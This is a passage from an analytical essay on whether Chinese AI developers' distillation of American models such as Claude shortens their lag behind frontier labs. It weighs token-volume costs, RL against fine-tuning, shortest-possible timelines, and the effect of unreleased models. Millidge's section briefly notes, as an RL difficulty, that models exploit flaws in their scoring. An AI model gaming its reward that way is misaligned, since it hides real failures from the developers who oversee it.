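Remler and Hayum make the fullest case for a large effect. They argue that successful companies in a fiercely competitive market would not run such elaborate campaigns without benefiting from them. They quote Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". They also point out that China has little equivalent of the American companies that sell expert-written training data and practice environments for RL.

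The first argument shows only that distillation is worth its price, which may be low. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the researcher Nathan Lambert, estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude in the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. If Claude uses 200 billion parameters for each token and chips generate text at a tenth of their training speed, producing 400 billion tokens would take about 1.1 million chip-hours, or $2.2 million at $2 an hour. MiniMax alone spent $180 million on compute in nine months. Anthropic charges more than its costs, but a company could rationally pay for these outputs even if they made only a modest difference.

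Lambert thinks that much data is enough to improve post-training meaningfully. It is at least seven times the 20 billion tokens the Allen Institute used for supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3. Even so, he wrote in February that distillation was not a crucial factor in Chinese developers' post-training and that its effect would be hard to express as a time gap. Anthropic has since reported much larger campaigns, including 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, so he based that judgment on volumes that were far too low.

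By the summer, after the Kimi K3 dispute, Lambert thought distillation's effect was shrinking. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he replied to the technology writer Ben Thompson, who had said that distillation now happens during RL and is becoming more important. Lambert thinks developers use a stronger model's outputs mainly for SFT, often to get started in a new field such as advanced physics. They then still have to create and filter more data and run large-scale RL, and as RL grows, the SFT step accounts for less of the final result. He also thinks that using the strongest models as graders throughout RL would cost too much and wouldn't help greatly.

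Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, wrote in June 2026 that losing access to American models would not massively hamper Chinese developers, because the large gains come from RL on a model's own attempts. He thinks that finding the first few correct answers rarely holds RL back, and that developers have more trouble building varied practice environments, preventing models from exploiting flaws in the scoring, and dealing with unreliable graders.

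In mathematics, DeepSeek's R1-Zero came within two points of R1 on AIME without any worked examples to start from. But DeepSeek's 32B model did far better with distillation than with reinforcement learning alone, so a teacher's traces seem to help most when the student is weak or the task is hard for it, as many long agent tasks are.

For such cases, Millidge instead suggests generating many attempts, training on the successful ones and repeating. He admits that this uses compute inefficiently, which is a serious drawback for a developer short of compute.

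Both sides agree that China lacks a strong market for training data but disagree about how long that will last. Interconnected, a newsletter whose author visited most of the leading Chinese AI companies in 2026, reports that one team tried Chinese data suppliers and found the quality poor. It still calls the loss of distillation "a temporary setback", because selling data is an easy business to enter and demand would bring in suppliers. Millidge adds that American companies effectively distil from people by paying experts to write out their reasoning, and that China has plenty of experts it could pay.

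Interconnected also argues that only independent companies depend much on distillation, because large technology groups have data from their other businesses. Anthropic's September figures cast doubt on this, since most of the exchanges it counted came from Alibaba, one of the largest groups.

The timing casts doubt on the official's claim. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, plots Epoch AI's scores for American and Chinese models. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. American agencies date the large distillation campaigns to late 2024 onwards. So most of the narrowing came before or just as the campaigns began, and the gap widened while they were under way.

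The chart doesn't support the idea that industrial-scale collection closed the gap. The gap might have widened more without the campaigns, though, and developers were already training on ChatGPT's answers in 2023. SCSP itself says that convergence doesn't establish causation and credits Chinese engineers with real advances.

On this evidence, the outputs of American models have probably saved followers some months, especially on agent tasks, but there is no good reason to think they account for more than half of the 11 months. Published methods, open-weight teachers and followers' own RL can all partly replace those outputs.

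### The shortest possible lag

A follower needs access to a model before it can collect the model's outputs, train on them and test the result. Collection can take as little as two weeks, judging by the campaigns that Anthropic reported. A few days of fine-tuning, three weeks of RL and perhaps two weeks of testing bring the total to about two months, if the follower already has a strong enough base model and everything works the first time.

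A follower that also needs a new base model has to add about three months for a large training run, by Epoch AI's rough figure, which brings the total to about five months. This is close to the measured lags, which suggests that the better-organised followers don't waste much time. They could shorten the wait by pretraining their next model before the leader releases its own, then adding the leader's outputs at the end.

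The leader's employees may have had a model for months by the time a follower copies it. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it on 7 April for selected customers and launched Fable 5, a related model of similar ability, on 9 June. A follower that took two months after the June launch to make a perfect copy would still have been over five months behind Anthropic's internal access.

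These limits apply only to learning from a model's outputs. A follower can start work on a new idea as soon as it hears about the idea, or discover the idea first. DeepSeek had no access to o1's full reasoning traces, but it released R1 a little over four months after OpenAI announced o1-preview.

### Whether followers can overtake

In the formula, a follower catches up when m equals R. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it would need shortcuts that made its compute ten times as effective, about twice the highest figure in the table of multipliers. It could also catch up by getting more chips. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese companies is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is much less certain about the longer run because China may make more of its own chips.

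A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher. Interconnects cites Claude Sonnet, which was at one point ahead of Anthropic's larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from unreleased versions of Opus. Xiaomi's merged student also narrowly beat the best of its specialist teachers on most tests. A follower can get close by training on the leader's outputs and then continue with its own RL, which isn't limited by a teacher, though the leader can also run RL with more compute.

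Followers have already overtaken leaders in some narrow areas. Kimi K3 came first in WebDev Arena, where people compare web pages that models built. Moonshot also reported that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks, but Moonshot chose the benchmarks, which included no long-context tests and little advanced mathematics.

Whether Chinese models are forecast to overtake American ones overall depends on which index the forecaster extends. In July, scaling01 fitted trends to Artificial Analysis's index and the ECI. On the first, Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027, and Moonshot would pass Anthropic as early as February 2027. On the ECI, Chinese models would never pass American ones, as Anthropic was gaining 18 points a year even without counting Mythos Preview, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. The February date looks very unlikely, given an 18-point gap on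 Artificial Analysis's index in November.

### When leaders keep their best models

An unreleased model makes the measured lag too short, because Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results. It also lengthens the real lag, because followers can't learn from it.

Mythos Preview shows the size of the first effect. Compared with released models, Kimi K3 was about five months behind. scaling01 estimated when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, which would score about 161 on the ECI. The trend for all leading Chinese models reaches that score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai reach it in late December 2026, almost nine months after the announcement. Counting from when Anthropic's own staff got the model would add over a month to both figures.

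The second effect depends on how much compute distillation saves. Losing the outputs of American models completely would add three to five months to the lag if those outputs halve the compute a follower needs, and about one to two months if they save only a quarter. The follower could still learn from the leader's older models, so the full effect would appear only after the leader had moved well beyond every model it sold.

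A leader can use an unreleased model for its own research. It can also use the model to write training data for smaller models that it sells, as Interconnects says leading companies already do. Followers can learn from those smaller models, but they get a weakened version of the original.

That last use could make the lead grow even if the ratio of chips stayed the same. Suppose better methods and more chips together multiply the leader's effective compute by 20 each year and the follower's by only 15. After a year, a tenfold advantage would become 13.3-fold, adding about 1.3 months to the lead. The lead would grow by the same amount each following year, or by more if the leader's models kept getting better at research. In April 2026, Epoch AI considered these gains at most noticeable but expected them to become important within a few years.

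Leaders lose sales when they keep their models private, and they need that revenue to buy the compute that keeps them ahead. Interconnects therefore calls it unlikely that any leading company will soon stop selling access to its models through an API. Using a model internally for a while before releasing it costs less, because the leader still sells it eventually. Each month of delay pushes back the earliest date a follower can have a copy by about a month.
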